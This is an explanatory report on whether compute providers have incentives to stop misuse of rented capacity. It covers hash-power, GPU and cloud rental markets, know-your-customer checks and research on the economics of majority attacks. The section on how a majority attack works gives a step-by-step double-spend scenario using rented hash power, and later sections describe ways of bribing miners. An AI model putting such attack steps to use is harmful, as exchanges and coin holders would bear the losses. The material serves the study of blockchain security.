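# Compute providers' incentives and controls against misuse of rented computing capacity

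## What computing capacity can be rented, and how is it misused?

People and companies rent out computing capacity by the month, the hour or the second. Customers use it to run websites, mine cryptocurrency, render films and train artificial intelligence (AI) models without buying machines. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) use the term compute provider for an entity that gives others access to computing power and infrastructure. Taken broadly, the term covers both the owner of a single mining machine and a cloud company with data centres on several continents.

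Some customers use rented machines to defraud, attack or endanger others, and then return them. A provider's incentive to stop them depends largely on how much it knows about the customer and whether the harm affects anything the provider owns.

Much short-term rental takes place on spot markets, where buyers get capacity immediately at a price that moves with supply and demand. Sellers on these markets often know little about their buyers. The usual proposed remedy is know your customer (KYC), which means checking a customer's identity, and sometimes its ownership and intended use, before and during service. In *KYC is (Becoming) a Key Legal Requirement for Mining Pool Providers*, Hozjan (2025), who runs the mining-capacity marketplace NiceHash, traces the practice to 1970s rules that required banks to record transactions and report suspicious ones.

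### Hash-power marketplaces

Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies record payments in a blockchain, a shared record that no bank or company controls. Machines compete to add each new batch of transactions, called a block. *Pricing Security in Proof-of-Work Systems* (Bissias, Böhme and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest. Each machine runs a summary of its proposed block through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict, and changes one number in the summary on every try until the output falls below a target. A winning number is called proof of work because finding one takes a great deal of computation. The winner collects newly issued coins and transaction fees. The people who run the machines are called miners, and the rate at which their machines guess is their hash power. The network adjusts the target so that blocks arrive at a steady pace, about one every ten minutes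 on Bitcoin, however many machines take part.

Most mining on the large networks uses specialised chips that can run only one mining algorithm and have little value for anything else. Their owner can mine any coin that uses that algorithm. Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash share one, and Bissias and colleagues note that switching between them costs almost nothing. The owner can also rent the chips' computing power to someone else. MiningBoard's *What Is a Hashpower Marketplace?* (2026), a guide for miners, names NiceHash and Mining Rig Rentals as the two marketplaces that matter.

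A renter of hash power has no access to the machine itself. At Mining Rig Rentals, the owner keeps full control of the hardware, and the renter chooses only a mining pool, which is a server that hands out work to many machines and divides the rewards. The marketplace's servers then instruct the owner's machine to connect to that pool. An attacker can still set up a pool with altered software and have the rented machines work on a different version of the blockchain.

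NiceHash runs an order book that combines hash power from many owners and sells it as one generic product. It supplies none of its own. The buyer chooses an algorithm, a pool, a price and a budget, and can cap the speed of delivery. Under the terms of NiceHash (2023), owners sold to "undefined" buyers, an email address and a password were enough to open an account, and all payments were in cryptocurrency. NiceHash checked identity only on particular occasions, such as a change of email address. According to Kryptex's *Nicehash Alternative* (2024), a rival's pitch to unhappy NiceHash users, know-your-customer (KYC) checks became mandatory for all NiceHash users in November 2024. NiceHash therefore knows more about its buyers than it used to, but owners who sell through an order book still have no occasion to learn who the buyers are.

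Owners list their machines on Mining Rig Rentals at prices they choose, and each rental is an individual contract. MiningBoard estimates that a machine is idle about 55% of the time. Mining Rig Rentals accepts only cryptocurrency and does not routinely collect identifying information, though it may demand documents if it suspects fraud or sees a legal need. It relies partly on FinCEN's *Application of Money Services Business regulations to the rental of computer systems* (2014), a ruling in which the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau found that renting out mining computers does not make a company a money transmitter. Mining Rig Rentals also lets brokers list other people's hash power, provided they tell those suppliers where it may end up.

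The mining company Braiins takes on more of the transaction itself. Under its *Terms of Use*, it is always the seller, whether the hash power comes from its own machines or from another supplier. A buyer registers with a Telegram account and an email address, pays in bitcoin and names a destination for the hash power, which Braiins does not review or approve. Braiins may ask for identity documents, for instance when a purchase is large. It sells hash power through an order book and also reserves it for future dates under contract.

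Whether a market is thin, with so little on offer that a single large buyer moves the price or exhausts the supply, depends heavily on which coin the buyer is targeting. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020) reports that the marketplace NiceHash did not have enough hash power on offer for an attack on Bitcoin or on Ethereum, which still used proof of work at the time. For a small coin called Expanse, buyers could regularly find 70 times the network's entire hash power.

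### Peer-to-peer GPU marketplaces

Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images, are far more versatile than mining chips. They are used to train AI models, render film and mine some cryptocurrencies. Their owners rent them to strangers on peer-to-peer marketplaces.

Vast.ai runs one of these marketplaces. Its hosts range from people with one gaming computer to professional data centres. The hosts set their own prices, and Vast.ai provides the software, listings and billing. The company put its share of the revenue at 25% in *FAQ Hosting*, an early help page.

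The renter gets an isolated section of the host's machine and can run software of their choice there, which is much more than a renter of hash power gets. The host learns little about what that software is for. Vast.ai told renters in *FAQ Hosting* that hosts would find it hard to locate any particular client's data, and hosts have no established way to message their renters. Vast.ai itself knows more, since its *Privacy Policy* (2025) provides for collecting a user's name, address, email address, telephone number and payment details. However, users supply much of this information themselves, and a self-reported name is weaker evidence of identity than a passport.

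The anonymity applies to both renters and machine operators. Nanos, Nishball and Patel found in *Vast.ai*, their review of the marketplace, that it shows renters which country a machine is in but not who operates it. Renters can pay by credit card or through the cryptocurrency services Coinbase and Crypto.com. Some matching services limit who can use them, such as NVIDIA's, whose *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* restrict it to organisations that need GPU capacity and the infrastructure firms that supply it.

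### Cloud spot capacity

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google rent out machines in their data centres. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents servers, storage or chips over the internet and runs its own software on them.

Demand for these machines varies, and cloud companies sell idle ones at a discount as spot capacity. In return, the company may take a machine back when someone wants it at full price. Vast.ai's cheapest rentals work similarly, but the company wrote in *FAQ Hosting* that its customers bid directly against each other, whereas Amazon and Google did not run a direct auction.

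In a cloud spot market, the cloud company owns the machines, runs the market and sells the capacity. "Spot" describes the price and length of the rental. Spot buyers are no more anonymous than the company's other customers, because they order through the same account and with the same payment details as for any other cloud service.

### Cloud accounts and long contracts

Customers who cannot tolerate interruptions pay the regular rate through a standing account, or reserve capacity for months or years. AI developers depend heavily on such rentals because most cannot practically build and maintain their own data centres, as Egan and Heim explain. The provider bills by the chip-hour, so it knows how much computing each customer uses, and it can cut off access at any time. A manufacturer that sells a chip outright has neither advantage. The provider ordinarily learns more about a customer that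 signs a long contract for thousands of chips, since the two sides have to negotiate and the customer has to show that it can pay.

Usage records do not show who the customer is, though. When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before giving access to advanced AI chips. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, criminals buy and sell stolen login details, often for dormant accounts, and hide behind layers of resellers. So the name on an account may belong to an innocent customer or a reseller.

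### How a majority attack works

A blockchain can split in two when miners extend it in different ways. The computers on the network then follow the longer chain and drop the other. In a majority attack, or 51% attack, an attacker exploits this rule by taking over most of a network's hash power to rewrite its recent transactions. The usual aim is a double-spend, in which the attacker spends coins, then erases the payment from the record so the coins can be spent again.

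Suppose a small cryptocurrency adds a block every ten minutes, and an attacker rents 20% more hash power than all the honest miners have together.

1. The attacker deposits 1,000 coins at an exchange, a business that swaps one currency for another. The deposit enters the next public block.
2. The rented machines start building a second chain in secret, branching off just before the deposit. In this version, the 1,000 coins go to another address that the attacker controls.
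3. The exchange waits for twenty blocks, a little over three hours, before it trusts the deposit. The attacker then swaps the coins for bitcoin and withdraws the bitcoin.
4. By now the honest miners have added twenty blocks and the rented machines about 24. The attacker publishes the secret chain, and the network adopts it because it is longer.
5. The deposit has vanished from the record. The attacker holds both the bitcoin and the original 1,000 coins, and the exchange bears the loss.

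The attack can undo payments, but it cannot spend a stranger's coins, because every payment needs a digital signature from the coins' owner. A wait of twenty blocks is realistic, since Bitcoin Gold reached that number after double-spends on its network, according to *The security of the Coordicide* (2022). A longer wait makes the attacker rent for longer, but it does not defeat an attacker who keeps a majority of the computing power. According to *Profitable Double-Spending Attacks* (2019), the chance of success rises with the attacker's computing power, and success is certain once that power exceeds the rest of the network's. Before rental markets existed, an attacker had to buy or already own that much hardware, whereas the attacker in the example rents it for one afternoon.

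### Who bears the harm

The only kind of misuse that directly threatens the value of an owner's machines is an attack on the network from which they earn their income. The exchange loses first. If holders of the coin then lose confidence and its price falls, every machine that mines it earns less, and a machine that can mine nothing else loses much of its resale value. Bissias and colleagues found, in data from 2018 to 2020, that miners quickly moved hash power between networks when coin prices changed. This link between coin prices and mining is the basis of the asset-value deterrent, the argument that owners will not attack, or help attackers, because their own assets would lose value. But owners also have a reason to ignore attacks, since MiningBoard lists them among the events that can push rental income to two or three times what ordinary mining pays.

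Other renters harm people unconnected with the provider. They host malware on rented servers, flood websites with traffic until the sites fail, or use GPUs to guess passwords quickly. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, rented servers suit this work because they make a foreign attacker's traffic look domestic, and because the attacker can open, use and abandon an account before anyone investigates it. Cloud companies forbid such conduct; Akamai's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2019), for example, bans customers from flooding or disabling other people's systems. Such misuse may bring the provider complaints, lost customers or legal trouble, but the server still works as well as before and rents for the same price.

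When a barred or dangerous party trains or runs AI on rented chips, the harm falls on the public or a state. Egan and Heim's main example is a gap in US export controls in 2023. The rules restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese customers could still use the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim also worried about models that could carry out automated cyberattacks or help non-experts design biological weapons.

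A provider may have trouble recognising a customer who misuses rented capacity, because that customer can run ordinary training software and pay on time. Misuse is even harder to recognise when the work is spread across machines with many owners. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes peer-to-peer networks in which new machines can join a training run without a central authority's approval, and the run continues when a machine drops out. A customer who wants thousands of chips adds to demand whatever the purpose, which if anything makes the owner's hardware more valuable.

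## When does an attack reduce the value of the owner's own hardware?

The idea that attackers may be deterred by the threat to the value of their own assets goes back to Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that introduced the currency. Nakamoto imagined a "greedy attacker" with more computing power than all the honest miners together, who could use it either to take back his payments or to mine new coins. Nakamoto thought mining ought to pay better, because it would bring the attacker more new coins than everyone else combined, while an attack would undermine "the system and the validity of his own wealth".

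Nakamoto's argument was about the value of coins rather than hardware. The paper describes mining as "one-CPU-one-vote", and a CPU, the main processor of an ordinary computer, remains useful if Bitcoin fails. Specialised chips have dominated Bitcoin mining only since 2013, so the hardware version of the argument is newer than Bitcoin.

In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) interpret Nakamoto as assuming that a double-spend would cause a large and permanent fall in the price of bitcoin. They call the evidence for such falls weak.

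### What an attack costs if the hardware keeps its value

Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, an article that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2025, starts from the fact that anyone may begin or stop mining. Newcomers join as long as mining is profitable, and each one spreads the same reward over more machines. Entry stops when the miners' total costs equal the reward:

N(rC + η) = p

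- N is the number of units of mining hardware at work on the network.
- C is the price of one unit.
- r is the cost of capital (interest plus depreciation) for the time it takes to add one block, as a fraction of C.
- η is the running cost of one unit over the same time, mostly electricity.
- p is the reward for one block, in dollars.

Nakamoto expected the income from honest mining to deter attackers. Under free entry, however, that income only covers a miner's costs, so someone who rents machines by the hour gives up no profit by using them for an attack.

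Suppose that an attacker brings A times as much hash power as the honest miners have and needs it for t blocks. The attack does not pay if its flow cost, the cost of running or renting the machines for that long, exceeds the gain:

A × t × N(rC + η) > value of the attack

Because N(rC + η) equals p, the flow cost is A × t block rewards. In Budish's example, the attacker spends an hour making payments and then waits another hour for the recipients to hand over what they sold. A bare majority is expensive because the attack takes longer. With 5% more hash power than the honest miners, an attacker needs about 57 blocks on average and spends the equivalent of 59 block rewards. The cheapest attack uses 43% more hash power than the honest miners, takes 14 blocks and costs 20 block rewards.

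Bitcoin miners earned about $250,000 per block in the years before Budish wrote, so a flow cost of 20 block rewards would deter only attacks worth less than $5 million. To deter an attack worth $1 billion, the network would have to pay miners $50 million per block, or about $2.6 trillion a year.

Even these figures may overstate the attacker's costs, because the attacker collects the rewards for the blocks in its chain once the network adopts it. Budish proves that these rewards cover the whole cost if the attacker mines as efficiently as everyone else, the network does not make mining harder during the attack, and the coin keeps its price. Budish considers a complete absence of friction unrealistic, but much of the deterrent still depends on whether the attack lowers the coin's price.

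### Adding the loss of the hardware

An attack becomes far more expensive if the attacker owns the machines and they become worthless afterwards. Their owner then bears a stock loss, meaning the fall in the value of the hardware itself. An attacker from outside the network needs at least as much hardware as the honest miners have, so Budish's condition becomes:

NC > value of the attack

Budish leaves the flow cost out here because it is so small by comparison. To estimate NC, he defines the capital share μ as the part of mining costs that pays for hardware, or rC / (rC + η). The free-entry condition then gives NC = μp / r, and the reward needed to deter an attack becomes:

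p > (r / μ) × value of the attack

For Bitcoin, Budish takes a capital share of 0.4 and a discount rate of 50% a year, which is high because mining chips depreciate quickly and mining is risky. The discount rate is about 0.0008% for each ten-minute block, so r / μ is 0.002%. Without the stock loss, each block reward has to exceed 5% of the value of the attack. The network therefore gets about 2,500 times as much security for the same reward, and a payment of $20,000 per block would deter the $1 billion attack.

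Under the same assumptions, all Bitcoin mining hardware is worth $12.5 billion. Budish checked this figure against the retail price of a current machine, which was $4,983 in August 2023. Matching Bitcoin's hash power would have taken about 2.3 million of these machines, at a total cost of $11.5 billion.

An attacker who takes over machines that already mine the coin needs only about half of them, which halves the hardware at risk. A rental market is closer to this case, because much of the capacity on offer would otherwise be mining. But a renter owns none of the machines and loses nothing when they fall in value. The risk of that loss can deter an attack only by discouraging the owners, who may have reasons to rent to an attacker anyway.

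Hasu, Prestwich and Curtis (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *A model for Bitcoin’s security and the declining block subsidy* by estimating how much miners pay in advance. From conversations with miners and other experts, they estimated that about half of all mining costs go into assets that have no other use and wear out over two years. On these estimates, miners as a group have paid for a full year of rewards, or 658,800 bitcoin in 2019, before they earn them. A 5% fall in the price would cost them the equivalent of 32,940 bitcoin. An attacker who owned 60% of the hash power would bear 60% of that loss, and would have to gain about 21,000 bitcoin, then worth $187 million, to break even on a ten-block attack. The estimate of one half is rough, but even a large error in it would not change the conclusion.

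### How far hardware falls when the coin falls

Few attacks would make a coin worthless, so the size of the price fall matters. Let Δ be the fraction by which the price permanently falls. The miners' revenue drops from p to (1 − Δ)p, but their electricity bill stays the same. The money left for hardware therefore falls from μp to (μ − Δ)p, and the hardware loses a fraction Δ / μ of its value, up to 1.

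If a machine earns $100 a week, of which $60 goes on electricity and $40 pays for the machine, the capital share is 0.4. If the coin then loses 20% of its value, the machine earns $80, which leaves $20 after electricity, so the machine is worth half as much as before. If the coin loses 40% instead, the income only just covers the electricity and the machine is worth nothing.

The total loss in dollars is Δp / r, up to the point where the hardware is worthless. The capital share, meaning the share of miners' costs that goes into hardware, cancels out of this formula, so differing estimates of it don't affect the result. With Budish's other figures, a permanent 5% fall would cost Bitcoin's miners about $1.6 billion in total.

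The formula probably overstates the loss after a severe fall. *Pricing ASICs for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2020) treats a mining machine as a bundle of options, because its owner can switch it off when mining does not cover the electricity and switch it on again if the price recovers. This limits the owner's losses without limiting the gains. A machine that cannot earn anything today therefore still has some value, and that value rises if the coin's price becomes more volatile. Budish acknowledges that a richer model would include these options.

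### What else the machine can do

A mining machine that has another use keeps some of its value when the coin it mines fails. *Why Fixed Costs Matter for Proof-of-Work Based Cryptocurrencies* (Garratt and van Oordt, 2020), a Bank of Canada working paper later published in *Management Science*, models this limit on the owner's loss. In the model, F is the cost of buying and installing a machine, and V is the machine's value in its best alternative use. An attack can reduce the machine's value from F to V, but no further.

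They distinguish three kinds of hardware:

- Mining chips have no other use, so V is zero.
- GPUs have a partial alternative use, so V lies between zero and F.
- General-purpose hardware does other work equally well, so V equals F.

The loss in this model is the same as in Budish's formula until the machine's value falls to V. The owner therefore loses a share of the purchase price equal to Δ / μ or 1 − V / F, whichever is smaller. The table below applies this rule to a capital share of 0.4 and, for GPUs, an alternative use worth half the purchase price.

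| Permanent fall in the coin's price | Loss on mining chips | Loss on GPUs worth half elsewhere | Loss on general-purpose hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 10% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% or more | 100% | 50% | 0 |

Garratt and van Oordt then calculated how many coins an attacker would have to double-spend to profit. They assumed an attack of about 100 blocks by miners with 51% of Bitcoin's hash power, using machines that each cost $2,100 and consume $1,350 of electricity a year, and an annual cost of capital of 20%. If the price of bitcoin fell by 30%, attackers with general-purpose hardware would need to double-spend only 146 coins, because their only loss would be the fall in value of the block rewards they earned during the attack. Attackers with specialised mining chips would need to double-spend 303,070. Across price falls of 15%, 30% and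 60%, specialised chips multiplied the threshold by between 1,000 and 2,600.

A partial alternative use weakens the deterrent, but the deterrent disappears only when the hardware keeps almost all its value. Attackers whose machines kept half their value would still need 151,608 coins after a 30% fall. By the same formula, attackers whose machines kept 99% of their value would need about 3,200, more than twenty times the figure for general-purpose hardware. An attack lasts less than a day and a machine earns for years, so even a small permanent loss in the machine's value outweighs what the attacker loses on the rewards.

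The threshold also depends on the block reward, because miners buy less hardware when they can earn less. Bitcoin's reward of newly issued coins halves about every four years. When Garratt and van Oordt repeated the calculation with transaction fees at their 2019 level as miners' only income, the threshold for mining chips fell from 303,070 coins to 19,084.

They also tested whether miners are locked into their investment. If they are, hash power should grow when a coin's price reaches a new high but shrink little when the price falls back. Bitcoin followed this pattern. A 10% price rise beyond the previous record went with about 7.6% more hash power, while a 10% price change below the record went with a change in hash power of less than 1%. The hash power of Dash, which people could mine on ordinary processors, reacted strongly to price changes below the record as well. These data support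 the claim that owners of mining chips cannot easily recover their money, but they do not show that the owners would refuse to take part in an attack.

### Machines that can mine another coin

A chip that is useless outside mining may still be able to mine other coins. Garratt and van Oordt extended their model to coins that share an algorithm. Miners move between such coins until a machine earns the same on each, so the owner's loss depends on the fall in the combined income from all of them. If the attacked coin provides a fraction w of that income and the other coins keep their prices, the hardware loses wΔ / μ instead of Δ / μ.

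Suppose a coin loses half its value after an attack, the capital share is 0.4 and a machine costs $5,000. If the machine can mine nothing else, it becomes worthless. If the coin provides only 1% of the income available to such machines, the owner loses $62.50 per machine, and at 0.01% the loss is about 63 cents. Specialised hardware therefore gives a small coin almost none of the protection it gives a large coin that uses the same machines.

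The result depends on the larger coin keeping its price. If an attack on one coin drove investors away from all coins with the same algorithm, and all their prices fell equally, the owner would lose as much as if the machine could mine only one coin. In Garratt and van Oordt's data on five small coins with larger peers, hash power readily left a small coin when its price moved independently of the larger coin's, but tended to stay when the two prices moved together.

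*How Coinbase views proof of work security* (The Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026, reposted from November 2019) describes how the exchange Coinbase applied this reasoning. Coinbase judged a coin to be much safer if mining it was the main use of the hardware. At the time, it knew of no double-spend by majority attack on any such coin. Three coins designed to resist specialised chips (Bitcoin Gold, Vertcoin and Verge) had all suffered majority attacks. Coinbase had a direct interest in the question, since exchanges bear the first loss.

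A mining algorithm used by only one coin can still run on hardware that mines other coins. After attackers double-spent Bitcoin Gold in 2018, its developers adopted a variant of their mining algorithm that no other coin used, and argued that Bitcoin Gold would dominate the hash power for that algorithm. Coinbase objected that the machines were still general-purpose. Their owners could switch to the new algorithm by changing software, attack the coin and then go back to mining something else.

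### A lasting price fall and no chance to sell first

Budish derives his formula for a permanent fall in price. A temporary one does much less damage because a machine earns its income over its whole life. On the same assumptions, a permanent 20% fall would halve the hardware's value, while one that reversed after a month would reduce it by only about 2%. An owner who expects a quick recovery therefore has little reason to worry about an attack.

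Garratt and van Oordt found that attacks are more attractive after a steep fall in the coin's price, because the machines have already lost much of their value and their owners have less to lose. Hash power can still be high at that point, since miners who cannot sell their chips for another use keep mining as long as they can pay for electricity, so high hash power does not prove that a network is safe. A crash in a larger coin can expose a smaller one in the same way if both use the same machines. Garratt and van Oordt suggest that after a steep fall, exchanges should wait for more blocks before accepting deposits.

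Hardware could also lose its value without any fall in the coin's price. Budish and colleagues describe what some in the field call the "nuclear option", in which a coin's users respond to an attack by agreeing to change the hash function. Every chip built for the old function would then be scrap, including those whose owners had only rented them out. Users have overridden the normal rules before. Hasu and colleagues recall that a software error created 184 billion bitcoin in 2010, and that within three hours Nakamoto published a corrected version that undid it.

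A change of hash function would be much more destructive, since it would also ruin honest miners. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued in a 2016 essay quoted by Budish that a network can use this response only once, because if the attacker returns, there are no specialised chips left to make useless. The threat would also do little to deter owners who can mine a larger coin with the same chips. If Bitcoin Cash changed its hash function, its miners could use their chips for Bitcoin.

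The owner must also be unable to sell the hardware before its price falls. Selling in time is difficult for an owner who carries out an attack, because the machines have to run until it is over and buyers may hear of it within hours. However, the owner can offset some or all of the loss on the hardware by taking a short position, a bet that pays out if the coin's price falls.

### GPUs and cloud servers

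General-purpose GPUs meet these conditions poorly because their owner can put them to other work if a coin fails. The owner's loss then depends on whether other markets can absorb the GPUs. In 2019, Hasu and colleagues thought those markets could not absorb the GPUs used to mine Ethereum, then the largest GPU-mined coin. They expected a collapse of Ethereum to release so many GPUs at once that miners would lose most of their investment.

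Ethereum mining ended in September 2022, when the network replaced proof of work with a system in which people lock up coins as a security deposit. Coins still mined with GPUs can give GPU owners a stake in their success, but only in proportion to the share of GPU demand that comes from mining them.

In *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Pass (2026) analysed networks whose proof of work doubles as AI inference (running trained models). Pass wrote the paper while consulting for Pearl Research Labs, and the Pearl Network, which is built on this idea, has already launched. Critics argue that an attacker could sell the useful output and so attack almost for free. Pass replies that competition lowers the price of that output, and that the cost of a majority attack remains tied to the block reward.

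However, that cost is a flow cost. Pass counts the attacker's computing time, including GPU rental, but not any later fall in the value of the GPUs, which could still run inference if the coin failed. If Pass is right, useful work does not make an attack cheaper than on an ordinary proof-of-work network where miners' hardware keeps its value. But useful work also does not restore the stock loss that protects Bitcoin, which is the fall in the value of miners' own hardware after an attack.

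The value of ordinary cloud servers depends even less on any coin. Budish estimates that an attacker who controlled all of Amazon Web Services would have about 0.05% of Bitcoin's hash power, because mining chips are at least 10,000 times more cost-effective at hashing. Cloud servers threaten only coins that people can mine on ordinary processors. If an attack destroyed such a coin, the servers would go back to hosting websites and databases, and their value would hardly change.

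Most misuse of cloud servers and AI chips involves no coin, so in the model both Δ and the stock loss are zero. The resale value of its servers therefore gives a cloud company no reason to turn such customers away, though the company may have other good reasons to do so.

### Why fear of collapse is a weak foundation

The deterrent is strongest where an attack would destroy the coin. That collapse would hurt honest miners and everyone who holds the coin, as well as the attacker. Budish regards relying on collapse for security as a serious flaw, and calls it "hardly reassuring" in the published version of *Trust at Scale* (2025).

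A coin that collapses easily also attracts attackers who want to destroy it. *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining* introduced the term "Goldfinger attack" for an attack whose motive lies outside the currency, such as a wish to destroy it. A saboteur could also profit from the fall by taking short positions. To show how much money might be at stake, Budish added up the bitcoin futures contracts open in April 2024. They came to about $9 billion on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and $24 billion on cryptocurrency exchanges, compared with his estimate of $12.5 billion for all Bitcoin mining hardware.

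No saboteur could collect that whole sum. Hasu and colleagues add that short positions in a coin should become more expensive if traders know it is vulnerable. But they accept the basic problem and call the size of the price fall a "pick-your-poison" parameter, because a larger fall makes double-spending less profitable and sabotage more profitable. Rental worsens this trade-off, because a saboteur who rents the machines pays only to use them during the attack, while their owners bear the loss in the machines' value.

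Budish and colleagues prove that Bitcoin and similar networks cannot punish only the attacker once that attacker controls half of the resources. They imagine two groups of miners with equal hash power. One group is malicious, ignores the other and builds its own chain, which it publishes later. A computer that joins the network afterwards receives two valid chains and cannot determine which group was honest. Any rule that punished the attackers in this case would punish the honest miners if the roles were reversed.

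A proof-of-work network cannot confiscate mining machines, so it can make an attacker's chips worthless only by making everyone else's worthless too. Ethereum's participants instead lock up coins that the network can confiscate. Budish and colleagues show that such a network can punish attackers selectively if the attackers control less than two-thirds of the locked coins and messages arrive within a known time. Courts could also punish attackers, but the network would then rely on the law, which Nakamoto's design was meant to do without.

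## Why might an individual owner rent to an attacker anyway?

When an attacker rents computing power, the hardware's owners bear the stock loss rather than the attacker. *On The Longest Chain Rule and Programmed Self-Destruction of Crypto Currencies* (2014) criticised early thinking about Bitcoin for overlooking this and assuming that Bitcoin's users were more or less the same people as its miners, that miners owned their devices, and that computing power could not change hands quickly.

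The computer scientist Joseph Bonneau turned this point into an economic argument in 2016. Budish credits him with the early insight that the net cost of attacking Bitcoin might be very small. Nakamoto's reasoning applies to a miner who expects to keep a majority and has years of income to protect. Someone who holds a majority for only an afternoon has no such income to lose, so any deterrent has to work on the people who sell the capacity.

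### Three ways to buy a temporary majority

The simplest way for an attacker to rent mining capacity is to pay owners directly, usually through a marketplace. When Bonneau wrote, marketplaces typically charged up to 3% more than the expected mining earnings of the rented hash power. These deals are hard to enforce, because an owner can take the money and keep mining for itself. The two sides have to trust each other or a third party, which also makes it difficult for the attacker to stay anonymous.

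An attacker can instead set up a mining pool. Pools pay their members for near misses, which are guesses that do not win a block but prove that a machine is working. The attacker's pool would pay slightly more than the expected value of each near miss, a rate an honest pool could not match without losing money. It would pay only for work it could verify, and members could leave as soon as the payments stopped. Bonneau left open how quickly miners would move to a pool that paid better.

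In the third method, the attacker puts the bribe in the blockchain itself, by starting a rival version of the chain and leaving coins in it for whoever adds the next blocks. Those coins exist only in the rival version, so the attacker pays nothing if the attack fails. The miners bear the risk of failure instead. The standard mining software of the time would also have ignored the rival version.

If the attacker also collects the rewards for the new blocks, the net cost is only the premium. For a premium ε, k blocks and a reward of B per block, it comes to:

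k × ε × B

At a 3% premium, the Bitcoin attack that Budish priced at $5 million would cost $150,000. Bonneau expected competition to push the premium towards zero, since even a tiny premium pays better than ordinary mining. But such a low cost depends on the coin keeping its price and on owners asking for nothing to cover the risk to their machines.

### Why the attack might fail

Bonneau knew of no serious attempt at the attack on Bitcoin, and he did not claim that the attack was practical. He found no fully satisfactory explanation for the lack of attempts. Many miners might not know how to accept a bribe, but that becomes less likely as mining becomes more professional. An attacker also needs a lot of money up front and a victim who will hand over something of equal value. Recipients can wait for more blocks before they trust a large payment, but the attacker can make many small payments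 and reverse them all at once.

Counter-bids are a more serious obstacle. Miners whose blocks the attack would erase would lose their rewards for those blocks, so they might spend almost as much to keep other miners on the original chain. In the Bitcoin example, that would raise the attacker's cost from $150,000 to at least $5 million. The victim could also bid up to the full value of the payment, which would leave the attacker with no profit. However, everyone who accepts coins would then have to watch for attacks and be ready to pay miners not to join them.

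*Double-Spend Counterattacks*, by Moroz and colleagues, models this contest. The sender and the recipient of a payment take turns buying hash power, and under certain conditions the threat of a counterattack prevents the first attack. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) objects that this result depends on both sides caring only about the payment. An attacker who profits from a fall in the coin's price keeps that profit even if the victim wins the payment back, and the victim recovers coins that are worth less.

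Bonneau thought the most plausible explanation was that miners would refuse to help. Participating miners could see what the attack was for, and a successful one would damage the currency they depend on for income. But he saw a tragedy of the commons. All miners benefit if everyone refuses, but each miner who accepts earns more immediately, even if the attack fails. Miners can also collect their rewards at new addresses, so the others have no practical way to punish those who took the bribe.

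### What one owner expects to lose

An owner who cares only about money compares the premium with the loss that its own decision is likely to cause. It rents if:

premium > q × π × s × L

- The premium is what the buyer pays above the income from ordinary mining.
- q is the chance that the buyer is an attacker.
- π is the chance that this owner's refusal would stop the attack.
- s is the owner's share of the hardware that would lose value.
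- L is the total loss on that hardware if the attack succeeds, which depends on how far and for how long the coin's price falls.

Suppose that an attack would destroy $30 million of hardware value, each owner knows that the buyer is an attacker (q = 1) and the premium is $15. An owner with 0.1% of the hardware, whose refusal has a 0.01% chance of stopping the attack, rents because its expected loss from doing so is only $3. An owner with 30% of the hardware, whose refusal would almost certainly stop the attack, expects to lose about $9 million by renting, so it refuses. It would still refuse if its premium grew in proportion to its size, to $4,500.

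If the attack succeeds, the small owner's machines lose $30,000 in value whether or not it rented them out. It would therefore refuse the $15 premium only if it thought its refusal had more than a one in 2,000 chance of stopping the attack. If 1,000 such owners held all the hardware, an attacker could win over just more than half of them for about $7,500 in premiums and destroy $30 million of value. Telling the small owner who the buyer is would not help, because the example already assumes that it knows.

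Newman formalizes this argument. Budish's analysis implies that an attacker has to compensate miners for everything they would lose if the attack succeeded. In Newman's model, the attacker compensates each miner only for the extra loss that the miner's own participation causes. A miner's chance of deciding the outcome is roughly proportional to its size, so its expected loss rises with the square of its size. In the illustration, an owner ten times as large as the small one would have 1% of the hardware and a 0.1% chance of stopping the attack, so it would expect to lose $300, a hundred times the small owner's expected loss.

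Newman then designs a payment scheme in which the attacker pays for every block and pays most when the outcome is in doubt, since a single block matters most then. The scheme's only equilibrium is for every miner below a chosen size to join the attack at every step. Newman applies it to Bitcoin, assuming that 60% of the hash power belongs to miners with no more than 5% each and that the rest stay honest. An attempt to reverse about a day of transactions would then almost certainly succeed, at an expected cost of fewer than 1,942 block rewards, or about $310 million at the time. Paying all miners for their full loss would have cost about 80 times as much.

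However, Newman's attacker has to credibly promise to keep paying miners if the attack goes badly, and in the worst case the payments reach about $60 billion. Newman suggests that an attacker might insure against this, but it is hard to see who would insure an anonymous criminal. The model is more convincing about miners' willingness to accept the deal. Newman points out that miners did not leave the mining pool F2Pool in large numbers when it manipulated the timestamps on its blocks for profit. This suggests that many miners tolerate some harm to a network for slightly higher pay, although false timestamps do far less damage than a majority attack.

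### Renting from a coin's current miners

Renting hash power that already mines the target coin is particularly useful to an attacker because it also reduces the hash power of the honest miners. *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (Gans and Halaburda, 2023) shows that the cost of renting it can be negative.

Their explanation is that an attack can raise the transaction fees earned per block. Suppose an attacker rents 60% of the hash power of a coin that normally adds a block every ten minutes. The attacker's chain adds one about every 17 minutes, while users submit transactions at the usual rate. More transactions are therefore waiting for each block, and the attacker can choose those that pay the highest fees. If fees rise from $20,000 to $25,000 per block, the attacker can pay the machines' running costs, give the owners the profit they would have made from honest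 mining and still keep $5,000 per block. In the model, any miner that can rent enough hash power on these terms gains from an attack, even if it has nothing to double-spend.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Blocks are full, so users compete for space by offering fees.
- Users do not lower their fees during the attack.
- No new miners join the honest chain.
- The coin keeps its price.

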